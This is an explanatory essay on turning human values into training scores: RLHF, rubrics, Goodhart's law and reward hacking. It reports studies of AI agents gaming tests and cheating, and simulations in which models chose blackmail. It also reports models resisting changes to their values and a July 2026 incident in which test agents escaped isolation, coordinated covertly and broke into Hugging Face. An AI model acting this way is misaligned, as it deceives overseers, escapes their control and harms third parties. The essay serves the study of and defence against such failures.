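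In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the exponential loss comes from asking people to compare answers that differ from those the language model would write, not from RLHF itself. When the compared answers match the model's own, a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards has a distortion proportional to η, which is within a constant factor of the best possible. Developers can meet this condition by collecting comparisons of their own model's answers.

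Distortion describes the worst-case population, so neither paper shows how much the users of an actual chatbot lose. In both, some loss is unavoidable when people only make comparisons. Asking better questions may help more than changing the algorithm. If half of people choose A and half choose B, one comparison per person can't show whether people don't care or are split into two groups with strong preferences. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough to distinguish these cases under fairly mild assumptions, and the time people take to decide may also show how strongly they feel.

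### Principles and rubrics as scores

Developers can also write down what they want and have a language model do the judging. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model compares answers according to a written list of principles, called a constitution, and its choices replace human votes in training. This needs far fewer annotators, and anyone can read the principles. But people still have to agree on which principles to include and what to do when two conflict. Halpern and colleagues point out that this moves the problem of combining people's values from judging answers to choosing principles, where Arrow's theorem still applies to any rule that uses only rankings.

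A rubric is more detailed, like a teacher's marking scheme. It might award a medical answer points for naming the danger signs and deduct points for inventing a dose. Model judges have some of the same weaknesses as human judges. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two models' judgements of some traits had a correlation of 0.71 when the models compared answers directly, but only 0.36 when they scored each answer separately. Separate scores worked better for overall quality, however.

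*PrivacyAlign* (2026) combines human notes with a model judge. People mark whether an assistant's answer leaks private information or leaves out something the user needs, and explain why. In one version, the judge is given these notes and compares new answers in pairs, scoring each comparison from −2 to +2. An answer's reward is its average margin over the others. If A beats B by 2 and C by 1, and C beats B by 1, the rewards are 1.5 for A, 0 for C and −1.5 for B. Because the reward is relative, an answer that leaks somebody's address can still get a positive reward if the others leak more.

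*Can AI Agents Be Aligned with Human Rights?*, by three Google employees (Vazquez Llorente, Javed and Prabhakaran, July 2026), tests human rights law as a source of such rewards. Two model judges assessed each of 100 simulated failures by AI agents under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and related principles, and also under a list of risks compiled from government policies and company guidelines. Under the human rights rubric, the judges had to consider how vulnerable the affected people were and whether the harm could be undone.

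In one case, an agent missed an earlier document and wrongly concluded that a surgical suture could be patented. The feedback based on the list of risks was to add disclaimers and recommend a patent lawyer. The feedback based on the human rights rubric was to consider whether a patent would keep the suture from poorer patients, and to suggest licences that would protect their access.

The second response takes account of people outside the conversation, whom users rarely consider in ordinary ratings. But someone who asked about a patent arguably didn't want a lecture on licensing. The researchers only compared the feedback and didn't train a model on it, so nobody knows whether it would change an agent's behaviour. They also left open what an agent should do when two rights conflict.

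### Whether everything still becomes one number

Critics say these methods still reduce human values to a single score. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values, relying on preferences instead. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) argues that a fixed objective oversimplifies values that conflict and change over time.

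The criticism is right about the last step of training, because the algorithm usually receives one number per answer, even if that number is based on many pages of principles. This matters most for absolute prohibitions. *UDHRBench* (2026) points out that RLHF rewards balanced reasoning, while international law allows no balancing over torture or slavery. If a rubric only deducts points for helping a torturer, a useful answer can still outscore a refusal when the judge thinks the risk is small, just as the care robot accepted a small risk of death for a little comfort. A developer can instead reject any answer that breaks the rule before adding up points, but then has to choose how sure the judge must be that an answer breaks it.

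However, a judge that gives each answer a single score can still vary the weights behind it. If it reads the whole conversation, it can give more weight to privacy in a question about a neighbour's illness than in one about a film star's career. But nobody can look up the weights it used, whereas patients' groups could see that the lung score's weight on distance had gone from 10 to 15, and object. Smart and colleagues worry that as model judges replace people, there will be fewer ways to contest the values in these systems. Publishing the principles helps, but a developer would also need to publish how the judge applies them to hard cases.

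### When approval rewards flattery

People like to hear that they are right, so a reward model trained on their approval may learn to reward flattery. Even a small bias in the votes can be enough. Suppose that 55% of the time, people choose an answer that agrees with their mistake over one that corrects it. The two answers' scores differ by only 0.2, but with β at 10, a model that started out equally likely to give either answer would agree with the mistake 88% of the time.

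In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users too much. The company said one probable cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the reward that limited flattery.

People also rate answers too early, before they see the consequences. A shop's chatbot might tell a woman that a walking frame will fold to fit in her car, and she might give it a good rating before finding out that it won't. *RLHS* (2025) argues that rewarding immediate satisfaction encourages deceptive or inaccurate answers. It proposes simulating what happens next and collecting the rating after the evaluator has seen the outcome. Models trained this way served users' real interests better than models trained on immediate feedback. But the method depends on the simulation being accurate. If the simulation wrongly shows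 the frame fitting in the car, the false answer still gets a good rating.

### Whether language models already understand human values

Some researchers think that translating values into scores matters much less than it used to. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that leading researchers were still debating in 2019 whether a machine could ever learn what people value. The most impressive systems at the time learned by playing millions of games against themselves. Language models instead learn from a vast amount of human writing, in which people often judge, regret and excuse what they and others do. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a job in AI safety in December 2025, says such a model "understands human values fairly innately now".

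This has made one step easier, because a designer no longer has to define "considerate" as a list of measurements before a machine can apply the word. Constitutions would be useless if models couldn't interpret them. But interpreting values correctly doesn't determine how to weigh them against each other. A model that can explain exactly why Ann wants the garden and Ben wants the singing still needs weights to choose between them.

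A model can also understand a value without acting on it. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites simulations in which leading models, acting as agents inside a company, chose blackmail or deception when it served their goals, even while acknowledging that it broke the rules. Researchers designed these situations to provoke bad behaviour, so the results don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. Training that rewards a model only for completing tasks could make rule-breaking more likely, because breaking a rule is sometimes the quickest way to finish.

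Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode" because models aren't yet really superhuman. He also thinks developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. The optimists may therefore be right about today's models without having shown that the same methods will work when people can no longer check the answers.

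### Measuring the utilities a model already has

If language models pick up values from text, researchers can try to measure those values the way economists measure a shopper's preferences. Pierucci and colleagues describe a team that asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then fitted a utility to each outcome with a formula closely related to Bradley–Terry. Larger models answered more consistently, and their choices among gambles came closer to what expected utility theory predicts. The team could also estimate the utilities from the models' internal activity with a simple formula.

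Some of the values were alarming. Models put their own well-being above that of humans in some contexts and valued lives differently depending on the country. Larger models were also more opposed to having their values changed. In a separate study, Seror tested whether about forty models answered moral dilemmas consistently. At least one model from each major provider behaved as if it were maximising a fairly stable moral utility function.

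These findings are a good reason to check a model's values as well as its politeness, but they are easy to overinterpret. With forty models, "at least one from each provider" is an easy criterion to meet. Forced choices can also hide incomparability in models, as they can in people. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to machines as well as people, since the same answers could come from a model that cares about the outcomes or from one that repeats patterns in what people have written about them.

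Consistent answers also don't show that the fitted utilities guide what a model does outside the survey. Researchers could test this by giving a model a task with real choices, such as deciding which of two emergency calls to forward first, and checking whether the utilities predict its decisions.

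## Testing and limiting a score under strong optimisation

A score can match people's judgements of ordinary behaviour and still fail once a machine searches for whatever scores highest. Suppose a care home scores a robot on minutes of conversation with residents, as a proxy for good company. This works on ordinary days because residents who chat with the robot for half an hour are usually happier than those who get five minutes. But a robot that maximises minutes will talk through lunch and keep residents awake at night. The home's records covered only days with 5 to 30 minutes of conversation, so they could not show how residents would fare on a day with 600.

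This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the familiar version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her wording is too sweeping, because plenty of measures stay useful as targets, and researchers have since worked out some of the conditions under which they do.

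### How much the winner owes to error

Write a candidate's score as

U = V + X

where V is its true value and X is the error. Suppose V and X are independent and both follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Candidates that score 4 then have an average true value of 2, and the other 2 points are error. In general, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out, the two parts share the score in proportion to their variances.

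Now suppose the error is occasionally enormous, so that the chance of an error above x is 1/x² for any x above 1. The table shows what happens, on average, when a machine searches more candidates and picks the one with the highest score:

| Candidates searched | Winner's score, normal errors | Its true value | Winner's score, occasional huge errors | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 18 | 0.3 |
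| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 180 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 1,800 | 0.003 |

With normal errors, a longer search finds a better winner, although the gap between its score and its true value also grows. If errors are occasionally huge, a longer search greatly raises the winning score, but the winner becomes no better than a candidate picked at random. Among a million candidates, the best true value is about 5, while the largest error is then in the hundreds or thousands, so the search mostly finds errors.

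A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that sufficiently heavy-tailed errors can remove all the benefit of selection, while true value keeps growing if the errors are light-tailed and independent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds a benign case, in which true value has a heavier tail than the error and optimisation stays useful.

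If a score's errors are independent of the true value, keeping only the candidates above some score can't leave a group that is worse than average, because a higher true value always helps a candidate pass. Real errors are often not independent. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption and found that the result stayed qualitatively the same when both the goal and the error were light-tailed. With a light-tailed goal and heavy-tailed error, they constructed a case in which stronger optimisation of the score lowered the true value.

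### Paying for the score with what it leaves out

A machine can also do harm when its score contains no random error. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell consider outcomes with many attributes, where more of each is better but resources are limited. If the score covers only some of the attributes, a strong enough optimiser drives the others to their lowest possible levels.

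Suppose a care robot has 12 hours a day to divide between helping residents walk, keeping them company, and cleaning. The true value of the day is the sum of the natural logarithms of the hours spent on each task, so each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before. The robot's score leaves out the time spent keeping residents company.

| Walking (hours) | Cleaning (hours) | Company (hours) | Score | True value |
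|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 5.9 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 5.99 | 5.99 | 0.02 | 3.6 | −0.3 |

At first the optimiser improves the day, because the robot was spending too long on company. Anyone who checked then would conclude that the score worked. Later, the optimiser gives up a great deal of company for tiny gains in the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that under conditions like these the loss has no limit. They suggest holding the omitted attributes at their starting levels, which requires knowing what they are, or letting people revise the score while the machine is running.

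Joar Skalse and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), call a proxy, such as an incomplete score, unhackable if no change of policy raises its expected total while lowering the true one. They found almost no unhackable proxies when they considered all policies, including ones that choose at random. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias summarise the result in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), saying that an unhackable proxy must either be trivial or rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does.

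A proxy that ranks a short list of policies correctly can still misrank random mixtures of them. Suppose policies A, B and C have true values of 0, 1 and 3, and the proxy scores them 0, 2 and 3, which gives the same ranking. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between A and C averages 1.5 on both measures. Switching from the coin toss to B raises the proxy score to 2 but lowers the true value to 1.

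The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how large the loss will be. A proxy counts as hackable even if it differs from the true reward only in how it ranks two nearly identical policies, so the size of the loss has to be measured.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Human judgements are expensive to collect, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model and checked the results with the gold model.

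They measured how far the language model had moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become. For the simplest kind of optimisation, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the divergence is

K = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of K, the gold score followed

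R = d(α − βd)

where α reflects how much the reward model helps at first and β how quickly its errors catch up. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score is 0.90 for the best of 10 answers, 1.25 for the best of 1,000 and 1.16 for the best of 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula, d(α − β ln d). Gao and colleagues settled on the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

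Larger reward models and more data made the fall in true quality milder. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because they can only slow the rise in true quality. It must have had another cause, such as errors that are larger for unfamiliar answers.

Those experiments used the GPT-3 generation of models. In September 2026 Aouad and colleagues asked how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M, that went into the reward model. Their theory puts the largest possible gain at roughly

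√(smaller of ln M and K)

so once the divergence passes ln M, pushing harder can't help. In tests with M between 600 and 300,000, the peak gain followed the square root of ln M closely. This is a discouraging rate. If the simple formula holds, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M and raises the gain by only 41%. The tests selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a model, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model again replaced people.

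Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained models to write stories, using judges that compare two stories at a time. A separate judge then rated the results on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess. In one run the rating climbed to 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, this means the model's stories at its peak would beat its later ones about 85% of the time. By then, a model trained with an off-the-shelf judge was rated slightly higher, at 542, although its peak had been much lower.

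The same experiments give a reason to distrust accuracy tests of reward models. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the separate judge more often on human-written stories, but judges that answered immediately trained the better writer in seven of eight matched comparisons. Accuracy on a fixed set of stories doesn't show how a judge will handle the new kinds of story that training produces. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning may not have caused the worse results.

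Not every imperfect score produces a rise and a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a score that is wrong by the same amount for every answer still ranks the answers perfectly. It also describes a prompt change that raised the measured match between a model's explanations and the reference explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had copied the right vocabulary but was no better at finding defects.

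### Gaming by current agents

Agents that can search files and run programs can raise a score in more ways than by choosing flattering words. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine such agents on ten kinds of task in September 2026. Most tasks make it clear that the user expects honest work, and contain a clue to a shortcut. In one, the agent has to use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken, but data attached to the image points to a file containing the coordinates. An agent that notices the clue counts as cheating only if it reads the file.

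Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7, and GPT-6 Sol scored 71.9%. An agent's rate in one category is a poor predictor of its rate in another. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in five categories but did so in 62% of mathematical research episodes. In one episode, the earlier Claude Opus 5 wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file with its next command.

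Phan and colleagues warn that a low rate shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they planted. It might take others, or behave differently with different software around it. Muse Spark 1.3's rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6% when they replaced the developer's own software with a general-purpose version.

The high cheating rates also need careful interpretation, because in several tasks honest work can't pass. The checker for a jigsaw puzzle, for instance, rejects the real number of pieces and accepts only a planted number. CheatBench therefore measures what agents do when honest work keeps failing, which isn't the same as how often they cheat in ordinary use.

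A short reminder at the end of the prompt made a large difference to some agents:

| Agent | No reminder | Told not to cheat | Told to submit its own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 59% | 80% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 3% | 4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 13% | 16% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 17% | 22% |

Reminders are easy to add and clearly worthwhile, but users don't normally tell an assistant not to cheat. Subtler changes in wording can also matter. In a separate chess test, the original prompt asked agents to beat the best chess programs, which is impossible without help. When Phan and colleagues instead asked for chess ability against "other players", GPT-6 Astra used a forbidden chess engine in 15% of games, down from 90%.

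Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, hid answers, exploitable bugs and opponents' instructions in 21 text games and used software to record each use, so they didn't have to rely on a model to decide what counts as cheating. The average cheating rate across twelve models was 17.2%, in games that the models won about half the time without cheating. In separate experiments, cheating became more common as the puzzles got harder. It also tended to recur once it had started, and forbidding it made it less common but didn't stop it.

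### Whether training causes it

These tests compare finished products that developers trained in different and mostly secret ways. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) came closer to isolating the cause. It tested four pairs of open-weight models, each model in eight settings. In each pair, developers had made the second model from the first with reinforcement learning for reasoning. In one setting, a customer service agent could protect its rating by not sending the feedback link to angry customers.

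The second model gamed the specification more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. A rate of 10%, for example, would rise to between 13% and 27%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere, which fits the large amount of code in the training. The smallest increase was in the pair whose first model had already learned from examples of reasoning.

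Some of the rise may come from greater skill. The weaker models struggled with the more complicated settings, and a model has to be able to finish a task before it can fake finishing it. Giving models more time to reason had only a small, uneven effect.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) observed the effect of training directly. They made text versions of nine small grid worlds that other researchers had designed for older learning systems. In some, the agent sees one reward while a hidden reward measures what the designer wanted. One of these is a boat race in which the agent earns the visible reward by stepping onto arrow tiles. GPT-5-mini stepped on and off a single tile and finished with a hidden reward of 12.7, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and got 48.4.

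The models received no description of the goal, so some bad results may reflect confusion. Telling one model to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9.1 to 22.0. Confusion can also produce good results. In a test of whether agents resist being switched off, one model got an excellent hidden reward because it mistook the tile that switched it off for something to collect.

When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the visible reward, the gap between visible and hidden reward widened. The models were competent enough to find a decent strategy at once, so they settled on it before discovering a safer one. Larger models and prompts that encouraged exploration didn't fix this. Grid worlds are very different from office work, but they let researchers see both rewards, which is rarely possible outside a laboratory.

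### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents taking a test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, to look for the answers. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit security flaws, and the models had fewer safeguards than its public products. They were supposed to work in isolation, but they got around the controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure before entering Hugging Face's systems.

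Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before anyone there knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents had reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials, but the company found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models and data sets. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models on 20 July and disclosed this the next day. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) said all the evidence suggested that the models were fixed on the narrow goal of solving the test.

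In August, OpenAI published a longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It calls cheating a primary driver of the incident, along with persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication between agents, and agents adopting one another's goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These previously unsolved tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

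The agents gained nothing by this. Most already had the correct answer from earlier cheating, but had read public material suggesting that the test also checked how they found it. They carried on for days to satisfy that check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

The incident resembles the care robot that gave up company for cleaning. The score recorded whether an agent had found the answer but didn't account for effects on other people's systems. Agents couldn't raise their scores on the hardest tasks through honest work, and those most involved in the incident were using an exceptional amount of computation. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe off-limits systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced this behaviour.

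Oversight failed as well as the score. An internal team had seen warning signs in late May, and the monitoring that OpenAI used elsewhere wasn't running on these tests. In a test built afterwards, the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Some agents found the message board and refused to take part. Most of this information comes from OpenAI, whose models did the damage, although Hugging Face's earlier disclosure independently supports the account of the intrusion.

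### Giving credit for stopping

One direct response is to change the reward for impossible tasks. OpenAI says it is expanding its use of graders that look at how an agent completed a task and reward the agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an honest failure earns 0, and cheating earns 1 if undetected and −1 if caught. If the grader catches half of all cheating, cheating averages 0, so even a small credit for an honest "I can't do this" makes admitting failure score higher than cheating. If the grader catches only a tenth, cheating averages 0.8. The credit would then have to exceed 0.8, and solving the problem would earn less than 0.2 points more than admitting failure. Credit for admitting failure therefore works best alongside good detection.

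Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested a simpler version on existing models without retraining them. Letting a model quit a task it couldn't complete substantially reduced gaming, and so did forbidding particular exploits, but neither eliminated gaming.

### A second measure and an early stop

A designer can keep one measure out of training and use it only to check the results. For a care robot, this could be a weekly conversation between a nurse and a few residents. In the creative-writing experiments, the separate judge revealed the fall from 803 to 501.

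Early stopping uses such a measure to decide when to end training. The designer saves copies of the model along the way and keeps the one that did best before the decline. The main drawback is losing any genuine improvement that would have come later. The designer can also stop training the judge early. Raychev and colleagues found that some half-trained judges produced a better writer than the finished, more accurate ones did.

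A second measure is still a proxy. Their second measure agreed with the votes of Reddit users on 79% of human-written pairs, and a limited check with a different judge was inconclusive overall. A second measure also becomes less reliable the more it is used to choose between copies of a system. If a designer compares 47 equally good saved copies using a measure with independent random errors, the one that scores highest will look about 2.2 standard deviations better than it is. Using a new set of residents or readers for the final check avoids this but requires asking more people.

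Designers can use Aouad and colleagues' formula to set the stopping point in advance, by letting the divergence grow only to about ln(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p describes how much of the data is relevant to a typical prompt. Designers can only guess p, and the limit depends heavily on it. With 100,000 comparisons, a p of 1 would permit choosing the best of roughly 270,000 answers, and a p of 0.01 the best of only 2,700. The formula is therefore more reliable for estimating how slowly the limit grows with more data than for estimating the limit itself.

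Researchers have tested both methods on real language models, though mostly small ones. The models that wrote the text in Raychev and colleagues' experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, and none of the studies used people for the final check.

### Penalties for straying from a trusted policy

The penalty for drifting in RLHF is usually a multiple of the divergence, so training maximises

score − λ × divergence

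The penalty keeps the model's answers close to the kind the reward model learned to score. It also preserves the original model's faults and makes unusually good answers as hard to reach as unusually bad ones.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty helped no more than stopping training early. At any given distance from the original model, true quality was the same with or without the penalty. They cautioned that this result could depend on their settings.

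Kwa and colleagues identified a worse problem. Suppose one answer in a million gets a score of a million because of an error. A model that gives such answers one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 1,000. Its divergence is only about 0.006, because its behaviour rarely changes. The penalty does little to prevent this, whatever its weight, as long as rarer answers have even higher erroneous scores.

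The two reward models they examined mostly seemed to have light tails. They scored tens of thousands of random and model-written texts, and searched for texts that one of the models would score too highly. Giving the best text they found as 1% of answers would have required a divergence of more than 13 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. These were small models from before 2025, and a reward that comes from the world, such as money earned by an agent, could have much heavier tails. Capping the score of any single answer prevents the failure that heavy tails cause.

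### Choosing at random from the good options

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a different limit, the quantilizer. It starts with a trusted source of plans, such as what human carers do. It ranks the plans by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the highest-scoring one.

With q at 1%, no plan can be more than 100 times as likely as it was under the trusted source. If the carers' plans injure somebody once in ten million, the quantilizer's plans will do so at most once in 100,000, even if every harmful plan has a top score. This limit holds whatever is wrong with the score, a guarantee that neither a second measure nor a divergence penalty can give.

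In return, the machine can do only what the carers sometimes do. The designer also needs a source of plans that very rarely cause harm. And the machine must choose a whole plan at once, because if it picks afresh from the top 1% at each of ten steps, the limit on harm grows to 100^10, which is too high to be useful.

Keeping the best of n answers gives a similar guarantee, since it makes no answer more than n times as likely as before. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both measured this method, so their results are indirect evidence for quantilizers. They suggest that moderate selection usually helps. The direct case for quantilizers is mostly theoretical, and none of the tests of current agents described here included one.

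### Treating the stated reward as evidence

All these limits accept the score as written and restrict how hard the machine pursues it. Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017, has the machine doubt the score instead. A designer writes a reward with certain surroundings in mind and checks that it works there. The machine treats that reward as a clue to what the designer wanted:

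probability of a true reward, given the written one ∝ its prior probability × the chance that a designer with that aim would write this reward

The last factor is large if the written reward leads to behaviour that scores highly under the true reward in the designer's test environment. It provides no information about things that were absent from that environment.

Suppose a delivery robot's reward subtracts one point per metre, and its designer tested it only on streets without flower beds. The robot now meets a flower bed that it could cross to save 8 metres. A robot that maximised this reward as written would cross. But the tests fit equally well with a true penalty of 0, 10 or 100 points for trampling flowers, which would make crossing worth 8, −2 or −92 points. A robot that averages over these possibilities values crossing at about −29 points, so it goes round.

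The original experiments used simple grid worlds, in which the method helped a simulated robot avoid a kind of terrain its designer had forgotten. The method would be much harder to apply to current language model agents, because somebody would have to describe the range of rewards a developer might have meant. None of the agent tests described here included it. The method can also make a machine too cautious, since nearly every street contains something new. It protects only what the machine can distinguish, so if the delivery robot's vision software classes flower beds as open ground, the robot will still drive across them.
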